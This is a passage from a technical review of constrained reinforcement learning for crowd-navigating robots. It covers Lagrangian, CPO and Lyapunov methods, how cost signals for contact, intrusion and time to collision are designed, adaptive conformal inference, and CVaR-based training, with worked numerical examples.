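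A neural network can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. If its action probabilities differ from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\epsilon$ in every situation, the visiting frequencies differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, that is $100\epsilon$. Two sets of frequencies can never differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only when $\epsilon$ is below 0.02. The bound also covers only what the network can represent. It doesn't guarantee that training on a finite number of simulated crowds will find the best weights, or even weights that meet the limit.

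The result also assumes a single, fixed transition rule for how the world responds. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the duality gap is nonzero when the limit must hold across a range of possible transition rules, but disappears when the range shrinks to one. In a crowd, the transition rule includes how people walk, so a designer who wants one limit to hold for both hurried and dawdling pedestrians can't rely on the theorem.

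Even with a zero gap, the right multiplier may not produce the right policy. In the two-route example, the routes tie at $\lambda = 4$, so a learner with that weight has no reason to prefer the 40% mixture to always taking the fast route, which incurs two and a half times the permitted cost. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example, in which a patrolling agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible between them. A simple random policy solves this task, but no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns it.

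One solution is to feed the multiplier to the policy as an extra input and keep updating it after training. The agent then provably meets its requirements over the long run, with nearly the best possible reward. But if a robot kept well clear of people all morning, its multiplier would fall, and it would push closer to them in the afternoon.

### Constrained policy optimisation and the Lyapunov method

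PPO-Lagrangian corrects excess cost after it has occurred. Other methods try to keep every update within the limit.

Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation (CPO) in 2017. At each update, CPO estimates how a small change in the policy would alter reward and cost, then chooses the change that raises reward the most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. If the current policy has an expected cost of 0.3 and the limit is 0.4, the update may add at most 0.1 to the predicted cost. If the policy is already over the limit, the update must reduce the cost. In effect, CPO recalculates the weight on cost from scratch at each update instead of gradually adjusting a multiplier. Because it relies on estimates, an update that looks safe may be unsafe if the cost critic is wrong.

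The Lyapunov method turns the limit for a whole episode into a condition on each step. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) starts from a policy that already meets the limit and constructs a Lyapunov function, which assigns every situation an allowance for the cost still to come. The allowance at the start is at most $d$. At each step, the cost incurred plus the expected next allowance must not exceed the current allowance. Any policy that meets this condition at every step also meets the overall limit.

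In their practical version, Chow and colleagues spread the unused part of the limit evenly. If the current policy costs 0.3, the limit is 0.4 and the discount factor is 0.99, an action may raise the expected long-run cost by at most $(1 - 0.99) \times (0.4 - 0.3) = 0.001$ compared with the current policy's action. One variant adjusts the network's weights to satisfy this condition, and the other adds a final layer that moves each proposed action to the nearest one that does. They show that CPO, apart from one of its checks, is a special case of the first variant.

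Tests of these methods have produced conflicting results. Ray and colleagues compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Some of the hazards move, but none are people. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The scores below are averages relative to PPO trained with no safety term.

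| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a safety term | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

CPO exceeded the limit on nearly every task, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the limit but lost three quarters of the reward, and with a four-legged robot it earned essentially none. Because plain PPO received no information about cost, these figures don't show how a well-chosen fixed penalty would have performed.

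Chow and colleagues found the reverse on simpler simulated tasks. Their Lyapunov methods, including a PPO-based stand-in for CPO, quickly brought the cost below the limit and kept it there, while the Lagrangian method fluctuated around it. Ray and colleagues suspect that their tasks were harder than those on which CPO had done well. The choice between the methods may therefore depend on how well the critic can predict cost, which is difficult in a crowd of 20 people who change direction without warning.

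### Violations during training

The oldest objection to the Lagrangian method is that it enforces the limit only at the end of training, if at all. While $\lambda$ is too low, the robot learns to maximise a reward that penalises cost too weakly to keep it within the limit. Chow and colleagues consider the method poorly suited to problems where safety matters during training.

Whether collisions during training matter depends on where the robot learns. Yao and colleagues trained their policy entirely in simulation and put it on a real robot without further learning, so the early collisions harmed nobody. In such work, only the finished policy matters. Most comparisons judge methods by their finished policies, according to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024).

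Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be too crude for tasks that involve people, so that training would have to move into the real world. When OpenAI released *Safety Gym* (2019), it described the ideal as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. Ray and colleagues therefore also measure the average cost per step over the whole of training. On that measure, PPO-Lagrangian incurred about a quarter of the cost of plain PPO, and CPO about two thirds.

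They concede that algorithms of this kind have a basic limit, because those that don't store past experience must keep having unsafe encounters to learn from them. Chow and colleagues met this problem in practice when they ran partly trained policies on a real robot to gather more data. A method that starts from a safe policy and stays near it suits that setting better if a safe policy is available, but one may be hard to find for a dense crowd.

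### Multipliers that overshoot

The multiplier can also oscillate. In the two-route example, let $\lambda$ start at 3.95 with a step size of 0.5, and let the robot always take whichever route has the higher value. When $\lambda$ is below 4, the robot takes the fast route, which has a cost of 1, and $\lambda$ rises by $0.5 \times (1 - 0.4) = 0.3$. When $\lambda$ is above 4, the robot takes the slow route, and $\lambda$ falls by 0.2. The multiplier goes from 3.95 to 4.25, 4.05, 3.85, 4.15 and back to 3.95. The robot takes the fast route in two rounds out of five, so its average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.4. But the policy in use when training stops has a cost of either 0 or 1.

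A real network changes more gradually than this and can settle on a mixture, so its swings are milder, but they have the same cause. The update responds to the accumulated excess, so the multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is dropping fast. By the time the cost reaches the limit, the multiplier is too high, and the robot becomes more cautious than the designer asked for.

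Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel recognised this in 2020 as a familiar fault in control engineering, where a controller that acts only on accumulated error tends to overshoot. They applied the standard remedy, PID control, which keeps the accumulated term and adds two others, one proportional to the current excess and one that responds when the cost is rising. The multiplier can then react at once to a jump in cost and drop back when the excess disappears. In Safety Gym tasks, this reduced the swings and the overshoot. However, the designer has to choose three settings for the multiplier instead of one.

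Chow and colleagues also report that starting $\lambda$ too high makes learning overcautious, while starting it too low leads to worse violations. They had to search over a range of starting values to test the Lagrangian method fairly. This weakens the claim that constraints free the designer from tuning, although training can correct a poor starting value but not a poor fixed penalty.

### Limits that no policy can meet

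A designer can also set a limit that no policy can meet. Suppose that in some crowd even the most careful robot, moving or standing still, is hit in 2% of episodes. If the limit is 1%, the average cost always exceeds it, so $\lambda$ rises at every update. The combined advantage approaches $-A_C$, and reaching the goal stops mattering. The robot then learns whatever behavior keeps contact lowest, such as retreating to an empty corner until time runs out. A very large fixed penalty has the same effect.

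Chow and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to reach goals in a simulated building with a limit on the total force of its collisions. Every method they tried, including their own, ended training above the limit. They blame errors in the networks, randomness in the task and a limit that was probably too strict. The policy was still useful. A real robot running it in an office covered 500 m among furniture and people, and sometimes stayed put when it couldn't find a clear path.

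If the multiplier $\lambda$ never stops rising, either no policy can meet the limit or training has failed to find one that does. The usual defence of the constrained approach is that this at least shows the designer something is wrong, whereas training with a fixed penalty produces a policy and no warning. To investigate, the designer can train a policy on the cost alone to estimate roughly the lowest cost the robot can achieve, then set the limit somewhat above it.

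When there are several limits, a robot may be able to meet each one alone but not all of them together. A robot that follows someone through a packed corridor may be able to stay close to that person or keep clear of everyone else, but not both. Both multipliers then rise, one favouring staying close and the other favouring keeping clear, and the robot's behaviour depends on which grows faster. The designer then has to weigh one aim against the other again.

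## What the cost signal measures

PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and the Lyapunov method push the designer's chosen cost towards its limit, whether or not that cost tracks danger to people. Designers can base the cost on contact, impact speed, distance, time to collision, or how far the robot enters a zone around a person or the place they are about to reach.

### Contact and impact

The simplest signal is the collision event, a cost of 0 or 1 whose average is the collision rate. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhiqian Zhou and colleagues, in *CAAI Transactions on Intelligence Technology*, as an example. A near miss scores the same as an empty room, and a light brush scores the same as a full-speed impact. The signal also doesn't record who walked into whom, so a robot standing still receives a cost of 1 when a distracted person bumps into it.

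Chow and colleagues wanted a robot that could touch a wall if necessary but would not ram anything, so they multiplied contact by speed:

$$C_t = \frac{\lVert \dot{g}_t \rVert}{T} \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if anything is within the impact radius} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\dot{g}_t$ is how fast the goal's position changes relative to the robot, which stands in for the robot's speed, and $T$ is the episode length, 100 steps. A laser scanner detects whether anything is within the impact radius. The episode continues after a contact and counts as a success if the robot arrives before its total cost reaches the limit.

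Chow and colleagues call the total "impact energy", but their cost grows in proportion to speed, while kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. Four steps of contact at 0.25 m/s add the same cost as one step at 1 m/s, although the robot has 16 times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed. The formula also leaves out the other party's speed, so if someone walks into a stationary robot at 1.5 m/s, the cost is zero. Nor does it distinguish between the things the scanner detects, so brushing against a child adds the same cost as brushing against a cupboard at the same speed.

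### Distance and time to collision

A cost based on distance starts before contact. Gong and colleagues use one for walls and other static obstacles:

$$C_t = k \max(0,\ 0.5 - d_t)$$

Here $d_t$ is the gap in metres between the robot's edge and the nearest obstacle, and $k$ is a fixed coefficient. Without the half-metre cutoff, the robot would incur a cost even when the nearest obstacle was a distant wall.

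For people, Yao and colleagues define the cutoff as the edge of a buffer. The robot is inside it when the distance between its centre and the person's centre is less than

$$r_1 = r_{\text{robot}} + r_{\text{person}} + 0.25 \text{ m}.$$

With a robot of radius 0.2 m and a person of radius 0.4 m, $r_1$ is 0.85 m. A robot whose centre is 0.75 m from the person's centre therefore intrudes by 0.10 m. At 2.5 units of cost per metre, that step adds 0.25 to the episode's cost, and a second step at the same depth brings the total to 0.5. The limit for the average episode is 0.4.

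Distance does not measure how fast the robot and a person are approaching each other. If the robot moves at 1 m/s straight towards someone walking towards it at 1.5 m/s, they close the 0.25 m buffer in 0.1 s. This is less than one simulator time step, so the buffer gives almost no warning.

Time to collision, often shortened to TTC, addresses this. Let $p$ be the person's position minus the robot's, $v$ the person's velocity minus the robot's, and $R$ the sum of their radii. If both keep their present velocities, they touch at the smallest $\tau \ge 0$ for which

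$$\lVert p + v\tau \rVert = R.$$

If no such $\tau$ exists, the time to collision is infinite. A designer can choose a threshold, say 2 s, and define the cost as the shortfall below it, $C_t = \max(0,\ 2 - \tau)$. ORCA similarly rules out velocities that would lead to contact within a short time. In the head-on example, a gap of 2.5 m gives a time to collision of one second, so this cost would be 1 while the buffer cost was still zero.

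A weakness of time to collision is that it assumes nobody changes course. CrowdNav's pedestrians can switch goals every 1.25 s, so a collision predicted 2 s ahead may well never happen. Time to collision also doesn't register when a robot is close to someone but not getting closer. A robot that moves beside someone at the same speed, 10 cm away, has an infinite time to collision.

The table compares four signals on the same encounters, using the radii above and 0.25 s steps. The last column counts only the buffer around the person's current position.

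| Encounter | Collision event | Robot's speed at contact | Shortest time to collision | Total intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot touches a person at 0.1 m/s | 1 | 0.1 m/s | 0 s | At least 0.25 m |
| Robot hits a person at 1.0 m/s | 1 | 1.0 m/s | 0 s | At least 0.25 m |
| Robot moves beside a person for 2 s, 0.1 m away | 0 | No contact | Infinite | 1.2 m |
| Robot and person approach at a combined 2.5 m/s and swerve when 0.5 m apart | 0 | No contact | 0.2 s | 0 m |

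Only the speed at contact clearly distinguishes the first two encounters. The total intrusion for the quiet two seconds beside someone is nearly five times the minimum for a collision, and the total for the high-speed near miss is zero.

### Sparse and dense costs

The collision event is also hard to learn from because it is a sparse signal, zero at nearly every step. A successful episode for Yao and colleagues' best policy lasts about 17.5 s, or 70 steps of 0.25 s. One such episode from each of their 128 parallel simulations yields about 9,000 steps. If the robot collides in 3% of episodes, only about four of those steps carry any cost, and that number falls as the robot improves.

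The cost also arrives long after the mistake. Yao and colleagues describe an episode in which CrowdNav++ heads straight for its goal at the start. Pedestrians gradually surround the robot until it has no way out, and it collides. The mistake was probably made in the opening move, well before the final command. A learner that receives a single cost at the end has to attribute that cost to the opening move, which is harder because the pedestrians keep changing direction.

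The Lagrange multiplier has a similar problem, because it responds to the average cost of only the last few episodes. Over 20 episodes, the observed collision rate can only be a multiple of 5%, so under a 3% limit the multiplier moves after every batch even if the policy's true collision rate is exactly 3%. With 100 episodes, the standard error is still about 1.7 percentage points.

Yao and colleagues therefore limit the accumulated intrusion instead of the collision rate, which they call spatial relaxation. Intrusion is a denser signal because the robot receives a cost at every step it spends too close to someone, and the cost grows as it gets closer. The robot can learn from a near miss, and the cost arrives within a step or two of the command that caused it. Yao and colleagues describe this as constraining behaviour rather than outcomes.

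Spatial relaxation replaces the original constraint with a different requirement, whereas a relaxation in optimisation normally still allows everything the original constraint allowed. A robot that never touches anyone but passes 0.2 m from a person for four steps satisfies the original constraint perfectly. Yet it accumulates 0.2 m of intrusion, which exceeds the 0.16 m per episode that Yao and colleagues permit. The new constraint also allows some policies that collide. It works to the extent that robots that stay out of buffers also avoid collisions.

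At each step the program counts only the deepest intrusion, so a robot that is 0.1 m inside the buffers of five people at once incurs the same cost as one that is 0.1 m inside a single person's. The program then adds up these depths over steps, so halving the step length would roughly double the total for the same movement. A limit of 0.16 m is therefore meaningful only for a given step length.

A dense signal doesn't require a constraint. The same intrusion could go into the reward as a penalty with a fixed weight, and Yao and colleagues trained one comparison policy that way. An experiment that changes both the signal and how it enters training can't show which change caused the difference in results.

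### Zones around predicted positions

The buffer around a person's current position warns the robot too late when someone approaches quickly, so Yao and colleagues add zones around the places where each person is likely to be next. One of their two forecasting methods assumes that people keep walking at their present velocity:

$$\hat{p}_k = p + v\,k\,\Delta t.$$

Here $p$ and $v$ are the person's position and velocity, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, and $\hat{p}_k$ is the forecast for $k$ steps ahead. The other method is a trained neural network, the Gumbel social transformer, which also takes account of how people influence one another. The policy receives forecasts for five steps ahead, but only the first two count towards the cost. The zone around each of those forecasts has radius

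$$r_2 = r_{\text{robot}} + r_{\text{person}} + \hat{\delta}_k,$$

where $\hat{\delta}_k$ is the uncertainty radius, an estimate of how far off the forecast may be.

In the earlier example, the robot's centre is 0.75 m from a person's centre. If the person is walking straight towards the robot at 1 m/s, the forecasts put them 0.50 m away after one step and 0.25 m away after two. *SoNIC*'s starting uncertainty radii of 0.1 m and 0.2 m give zones with radii of 0.7 m and 0.8 m, so the robot intrudes on them by 0.20 m and 0.55 m. The deepest intrusion sets the cost, which is $2.5 \times 0.55 = 1.375$. If the person is walking away instead, the robot is outside both zones, and the cost is the 0.25 from the ordinary buffer. At the same current distance, the cost is therefore 5.5 times as high when the person is approaching.

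These zones compare the robot's current position with people's future positions. A robot backing away from the approaching person receives the same cost of 1.375 at that step as one standing still, although backing away should reduce later costs.

The uncertainty radius also has to be the right size. The robot will rely on bad forecasts if the radius is too small, and the zones will cover much of the floor if it is too large. A radius fixed from training data could easily be wrong for a new crowd.

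### Adaptive conformal inference

Yao and colleagues adjust the radius while the robot runs, using adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021. Conformal methods put a region around a prediction so that it contains the true value a chosen share of the time. The standard version sets the region's size from earlier examples and assumes that new cases resemble them. ACI drops that assumption and corrects the size as errors occur.

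The method repeats a short cycle for each person and each number of steps ahead. First, the program forecasts where the person will be in, say, two steps. Two steps later, it measures the distance between the forecast and the person's actual position. If that error is larger than the current radius, the forecast was a miss and the radius grows. Otherwise it was a hit and the radius shrinks:

$$\hat{\delta} \leftarrow \begin{cases} \hat{\delta} + \gamma(1-\alpha) & \text{after a miss} \\ \hat{\delta} - \gamma\alpha & \text{after a hit} \end{cases}$$

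In this formula $\gamma$ is a step size, not the discount factor, and $\alpha$ is the share of misses the designer will accept. Yao and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$, so they aim to cover 90% of errors. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a miss widens the radius by 9 cm and a hit narrows it by 1 cm. The table shows how one radius changes as a person walks steadily, turns, and then settles into a new direction.

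| Error in the forecast | Result | New radius |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.20 m |
| 0.05 m | Hit | 0.19 m |
| 0.08 m | Hit | 0.18 m |
| 0.40 m | Miss | 0.27 m |
| 0.45 m | Miss | 0.36 m |
| 0.30 m | Hit | 0.35 m |
| 0.10 m | Hit | 0.34 m |

The radius widens quickly and narrows slowly, which makes the robot more cautious. Yao and colleagues tracked the radius on a real robot as a person walked in circles and then stood still. The forecasting network predicted the circling poorly, and after the person stopped, the radius took about three seconds to shrink almost to zero.

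A small step size reacts too slowly to a sudden turn, while a large one makes the radius jump about. Yao and colleagues therefore use a later version, also by Gibbs and Candès, which runs several copies of the update side by side. They use three, with step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The program scores each copy on its recent record and picks one at random, favouring those with better scores. As printed in both versions of the paper, the score penalises a radius that is too large nine times as heavily as one that is too small by the same amount, but for 90% coverage it should be the other way round. This may be a misprint, but if the program uses the score as printed, it will tend to pick radii that are too small.

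ACI reduces the need for accurate forecasts. Gong and colleagues use only the constant-velocity method and argue that this is enough because the radius expands whenever the forecasts get worse. A poor forecast therefore leads to a larger zone and a longer detour.

### What long-run coverage promises

The case for ACI rests on a short calculation. Suppose one copy of the update has checked $n$ forecasts, of which $m$ were misses. The misses have added $m\gamma(1-\alpha)$ to the radius and the hits have subtracted $(n-m)\gamma\alpha$, so the radius has changed by $\gamma(m - \alpha n)$ in total. Rearranging gives the share of misses:

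$$\frac{m}{n} = \alpha + \frac{\hat{\delta}_{\text{end}} - \hat{\delta}_{\text{start}}}{\gamma n}.$$

People can move only so far in half a second, so the errors have an upper bound. Once the radius exceeds that bound, every forecast is a hit and the radius shrinks. The numerator of the last fraction therefore stays bounded while $n$ grows, and the share of misses approaches $\alpha$. This argument needs fewer assumptions than most guarantees in crowd navigation. Apart from the limit on distance, it assumes nothing about how people walk, so it still holds if they speed up, form groups or react to the robot.

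However, the guarantee holds only in the long run, and encounters are short. Someone who crosses a sensor range of 5 m at a relative speed of 2 m/s is visible for at most 5 s, or 20 steps. If their radius grows from 0.1 m to 0.5 m in that time with $\gamma = 0.1$, the formula gives a miss share of $0.1 + 0.4/2 = 30\%$, three times the target. Over 200 steps, the same growth would give 12%. Likewise, in Yao and colleagues' plot for one pedestrian, coverage is poor at first and adequate after several steps.

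The guarantee also doesn't restrict when the misses happen. They tend to come when somebody turns or stops suddenly, which is when the robot most needs an accurate zone. A 10% miss rate is much less dangerous when spread evenly over a walk than when concentrated in the moments before people change direction, but both satisfy the formula.

Coverage for each person does not guarantee the same coverage for the whole crowd. If each of five nearby people is inside their own zone 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are inside at once only 59% of the time. For 20 people the figure is 12%. Yao and colleagues write that the radius converges to the value that covers 90% of errors, but this applies to a crowd whose errors keep the same distribution. With a fixed step size, the radius keeps fluctuating around that value and has to adjust whenever the crowd changes.

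The zones describe where people are, not whether the robot hits them. The policy can still enter a zone and incur the cost, which lets the robot choose the least bad route through a dense crowd. In the 12 m square with 20 people, zones with a radius of 0.85 m would cover about 32% of the floor if none overlapped, and zones of 1.1 m would cover 53%. If the robot could never enter a zone, it might have no route at all. Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) warn in *CoCoNav* that when planners repeatedly solve a short optimisation problem, treating cautious uncertainty zones as hard constraints may leave the problem with no solution.

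### How many collisions the limit allows

The constraint limits intrusion instead of the collision rate. The published settings of *SoNIC* are enough to work out what limit on collisions this implies, although Yao and colleagues don't do so.

By the time the robot touches a person, it has crossed the whole 0.25 m buffer, so the intrusion is at least 0.25 m and the step costs at least $2.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$. In the worst case, the robot incurs exactly that cost in every episode with a collision and no cost in any other episode. If a fraction $q$ of episodes end in a collision, the average cost is $0.625q$, and the limit of 0.4 allows

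$$q \le \frac{0.4}{0.625} = 64\%.$$

A policy could therefore satisfy the constraint and still hit someone in almost two-thirds of episodes. To guarantee a collision rate of at most 3% this way, the designer would have to lower the limit to about 0.019, or 7.5 mm of intrusion per episode, which would leave the robot almost no room to pass anyone closely.

The calculation assumes that the program records a cost at the step when the collision happens. The formula in *SoNIC* sums the cost over every step to the end of the episode, which would include the collision step, but the paper doesn't discuss this. If the program left out the final step, even the 64% would not hold. A robot and a person approaching at a combined 2.5 m/s cover 0.625 m in a 0.25 s step, so they could go from outside the buffer to contact with no earlier cost recorded. The zones around forecasts would usually produce an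 earlier cost, but perhaps not if the person had only just turned.

Actual collision rates are far below 64%. Most collisions follow several steps of growing intrusion, so they accumulate much more than the minimum cost. If a typical collision episode accumulated a cost of 2, the limit would allow collisions in at most 20% of episodes. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 1.2, at which the constraint alone would permit a collision in every episode, the robot collided in 6.24% of them. The collision penalty that they kept in the reward is what directly discourages contact.

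A designer who wants both a stated cap on collisions and dense feedback could keep both signals and set a separate limit for each. The collision cost would still be sparse, but the robot would already have learned from the intrusion cost most of what it needs to avoid people.

### Separate costs for people, obstacles and following

Gong and colleagues' person-following robot has three costs, each with its own limit. The cost for other pedestrians is the deepest intrusion into their buffers and forecast zones, as in *SoNIC*. The cost for obstacles is the half-metre rule given earlier. The cost for following is

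$$C^F_t = k_1 \max(0,\ d_t - 1.0),$$

where $d_t$ is now the distance in metres between the robot and the person it follows, and $k_1$ is another fixed coefficient.

A single limit on the sum of the three costs would let the robot offset an increase in one with a decrease in another. In their balanced setting, Gong and colleagues limit the cost for people to 3.6 and the cost for obstacles to 1.2. If the limit were instead 4.8 on the sum, a robot that stayed well clear of walls could incur the full 4.8 by crowding people. Separate limits prevent this and let the designer tighten one requirement without recalculating the others, although tightening one may make another harder to meet.

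Gong and colleagues set upper limits on the costs for people and obstacles because they regard safer behaviour as always preferable. For following, they instead require the average total cost to equal 3.6. An upper limit would be unsuitable because the following cost is zero whenever the robot is within a metre of the person, so a robot directly behind them would satisfy any limit. The equality, which they enforce by letting the multiplier go negative, makes the robot spend some of its time further back.

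Gong and colleagues' reward depends only on outcomes: success, a collision, or losing the person by falling more than 5 m behind. This person-following cost therefore provides the step-by-step guidance that progress rewards give in other designs. The constraint specifies a preferred behaviour that is only partly about safety, so the cost is hardly a measure of danger.

A designer can't read a following distance directly from a limit of 3.6, although Gong and colleagues say that their limits have a direct behavioural meaning. Converting the limit into metres requires the coefficient $k_1$ and the length of the episode, and the result is only an average excess over one metre. In tests, the robot trained with that target followed at an average of 2.35 m. The equality also constrains only the total, so a robot can meet it exactly by lagging far behind for half the episode and walking right behind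 the person for the other half.

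## Limits on rare events and checks at run time

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have rare but serious failures, so some researchers train policies to limit the cost of their worst episodes instead. Others check each movement while the robot runs, whatever the policy learned in training.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A intrudes a total of 0.16 m into people's buffers in every episode, perhaps by going 4 cm deep for four time steps. Policy B stays clear in 84 episodes out of 100 but intrudes a total of 1.0 m in each of the other 16, perhaps by spending two seconds 12.5 cm from someone. Both average 0.16 m per episode, the limit in *SoNIC*. But over the worst tenth of episodes, A averages 0.16 m and B averages 1.0 m.

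Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is this average over a chosen worst fraction of episodes. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev expressed it in 2000 as a minimisation:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\beta}(C) = \min_{z}\left\{ z + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ C - z)\big]}{1-\beta} \right\}$$

Here $C$ is an episode's total cost and $1-\beta$ is the fraction of episodes counted as the worst, so $\beta = 0.9$ for the worst tenth. For policy B, $z = 0$ gives $0.16/0.1 = 1.6$ m, $z = 0.5$ gives 1.3 m and $z = 1$ gives the minimum, 1.0 m. For policy A, the minimum is 0.16 m.

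The designer has to choose the fraction as well as the limit. B's figure falls to 0.32 m over the worst half of episodes and equals the ordinary average over all episodes.

CVaR is also of little use when the cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. If a robot collides in 3% of episodes, the worst 5% of episodes include every collision, and the CVaR is $0.03/0.05 = 0.6$. Limiting the CVaR is then the same as limiting the collision rate. Once the collision rate passes 5%, the CVaR stays at 1 no matter how much higher the rate goes.

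### Probability limits and limits at every step

A designer can instead limit the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if

$$\mathbb{P}\big(s_t \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } T\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

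They object that a limit on accumulated cost allows violations as long as the total stays low enough, whereas in driving even one collision is unacceptable. Their condition still allows a violation in a share $\delta$ of episodes. Because a collision ends a CrowdNav episode, each episode has at most one, so for collisions their condition is equivalent to the usual limit on average cost. The two conditions differ for events that can recur within an episode, such as entering a buffer.

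Training under this condition requires calculating how a small change in the policy would alter the probability of staying safe. Earlier work used approximations or lower bounds, but Chen and colleagues derived an exact expression. In effect, it treats safety as a reward of 1 that the robot receives only if every step of the episode is safe. A single brief intrusion reduces the reward to 0, so the signal is as sparse as a collision cost.

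The strictest requirement applies at every step. The table shows how the two example policies fare under each rule.

| Requirement | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average intrusion per episode | 0.16 m | 0.16 m |
| Average over the worst tenth of episodes | 0.16 m | 1.0 m |
| Share of episodes with any intrusion | 100% | 16% |
| No intrusion at any step | Not met | Not met |

A scores better on CVaR, but B scores better on the probability of any intrusion, because that measure ignores how deep the intrusion is. A designer who prefers not to use averages therefore still has to decide whether many slight intrusions are worse than a few serious ones.

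A chance constraint is a milder rule for each step, which caps the probability of a collision. Akhtyamov, Kashirin and colleagues (2023) note in *Social Robot Navigation through Constrained Optimization* that this probability is hard to calculate exactly even when the robot and the people are circles. Planners therefore use an approximation or an upper bound, or keep the robot out of an ellipse that contains a fixed share of the forecast positions.

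Small risks at each step also add up. If the robot had an independent 1% chance of collision at each of 70 steps, it would collide in about half of its episodes. The designer would have to cap the risk at about 0.04% per step to guarantee a collision risk of at most 3% per episode without assuming independence.

### Training against the worst episodes

Li, Guo and Li applied CVaR to the 20-person CrowdNav square in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (October 2026). They built on Yao and colleagues' 2025 policy, which they call GenSafeNav, but changed the shape of the zones around forecast positions and the quantity that controls the Lagrange multiplier.

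GenSafeNav draws a circle around each forecast position. Forecast errors can line up in one direction, for instance when a person keeps the same heading but changes speed. A circle wide enough to cover those errors also covers floor on either side that the person is unlikely to reach. Li and colleagues therefore use ellipses. For each person and each number of steps ahead, their program records the past errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ as vectors in metres. Apart from a small term for numerical stability, it then computes

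$$M = \frac{I + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i e_i^{\top}}{n+1}, \qquad S = \frac{M}{\sqrt{\det M}}.$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Errors that recur in one direction make $M$ larger along that direction. Dividing by $\sqrt{\det M}$ removes the overall size, so $S$ describes only the ellipse's orientation and proportions. The size $\tau$ comes from the online conformal update that GenSafeNav already uses, with each error now measured as $\sqrt{e^{\top} S^{-1} e}$.

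If the ellipse is four times as long as it is wide and $\tau = 0.3$ m, it extends 0.6 m from its centre lengthwise and 0.15 m sideways, and covers 0.28 square metres. A circle with a radius of 0.6 m would cover 1.13 square metres. An error of 0.5 m along the ellipse's length falls inside it, but the same error across its width counts as a miss.

The ellipse takes time to form because the identity matrix outweighs the first few errors. If every error is 0.3 m along the same line, the long axis is only 20% longer than the short one after five forecasts, and 67% longer after twenty. The program also never discards old errors, so the ellipse should adapt slowly when someone turns.

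In a test where people crossed the robot's route, the ellipses for one step ahead were only slightly smaller than the circles after ten steps. After 80 steps, the ellipses averaged 0.45 square metres and the circles 2.06. Over the whole test, the ellipses contained 81% of people's true positions one step ahead and the circles 77%, both below the 90% target. At step 40, coverage fell to 74% for the ellipses and 52% for the circles.

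A step with contact has a cost of 3. Without contact, the cost rises as the gap to a person shrinks below 0.1 m, and it can also rise when someone is within 0.25 m and the robot is in or near a forecast zone. The program increases these costs, up to a maximum of 3, when the robot is deep in uncertain zones. It then averages the total costs of the worst 5% of recent episodes, subtracts a budget of 8, and sends the difference to a PID controller that sets the multiplier $\lambda$.

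CVaR therefore controls only how strongly training penalises cost. The policy update still uses ordinary expected cost, as Li and colleagues explain, so for any given $\lambda$ policies A and B would still score the same if they earned the same reward. Policy B's bad episodes would raise $\lambda$, but a higher $\lambda$ would penalise every intrusion more heavily, including A's slight ones. Other CVaR methods put the worst episodes into the policy update itself.

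The budget also does not cap collisions. An episode with a collision and no other cost totals 3, well under the budget of 8, so a robot could collide in every episode and still meet the limit. As in *SoNIC*, the reward still includes a 20-point penalty for a collision. Because $\lambda$ cannot exceed 2, the constraint cost of a collision adds at most 6 points to that penalty.

Li and colleagues tested each policy on 1,250 episodes per setting. The crossing crowd had 11 or 12 people walking at about 1.8 m/s. In the merging crowd, 10 to 14 people converged on a narrow area. In the third new setting, three quarters of the people sped up partway through, from 0.8 to 1.8 times their usual speed. The table gives collision rates.

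| Test crowd | GenSafeNav | CVaR training, circles | CVaR training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 2.72% | Not reported | 2.24% |
| Crossing flow | 26.80% | 25.52% | 21.36% |
| Merging flow | 19.92% | 15.20% | 13.28% |
| People who speed up | 30.08% | 25.12% | 24.32% |

In the familiar crowd, the improvement is within the sampling error, and Li and colleagues claim no clear safety advantage. In the new crowds, the complete method clearly collides less often. Most of the gain in the crossing test comes from the ellipses, while in the other two tests circles already gave most of it.

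CVaR may not account for all of the difference between the two circular versions, because the new training also uses a different step cost, a PID controller and a small extra penalty for closeness, any of which could have helped. Li and colleagues did not train the version that would isolate the effect of CVaR, one that keeps these three changes but limits the average cost.

The safer policies also pass closer to people. The intrusion time ratio rose from 3.07% to 4.29% in the familiar crowd and was also higher in all three new crowds. Shorter detours behind smaller zones could explain part of this, but the circular version kept about as little distance as the elliptical one. This looks like the tradeoff between policy A and policy B, with more mild crowding but fewer collisions.

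### Safety filters and control barrier functions

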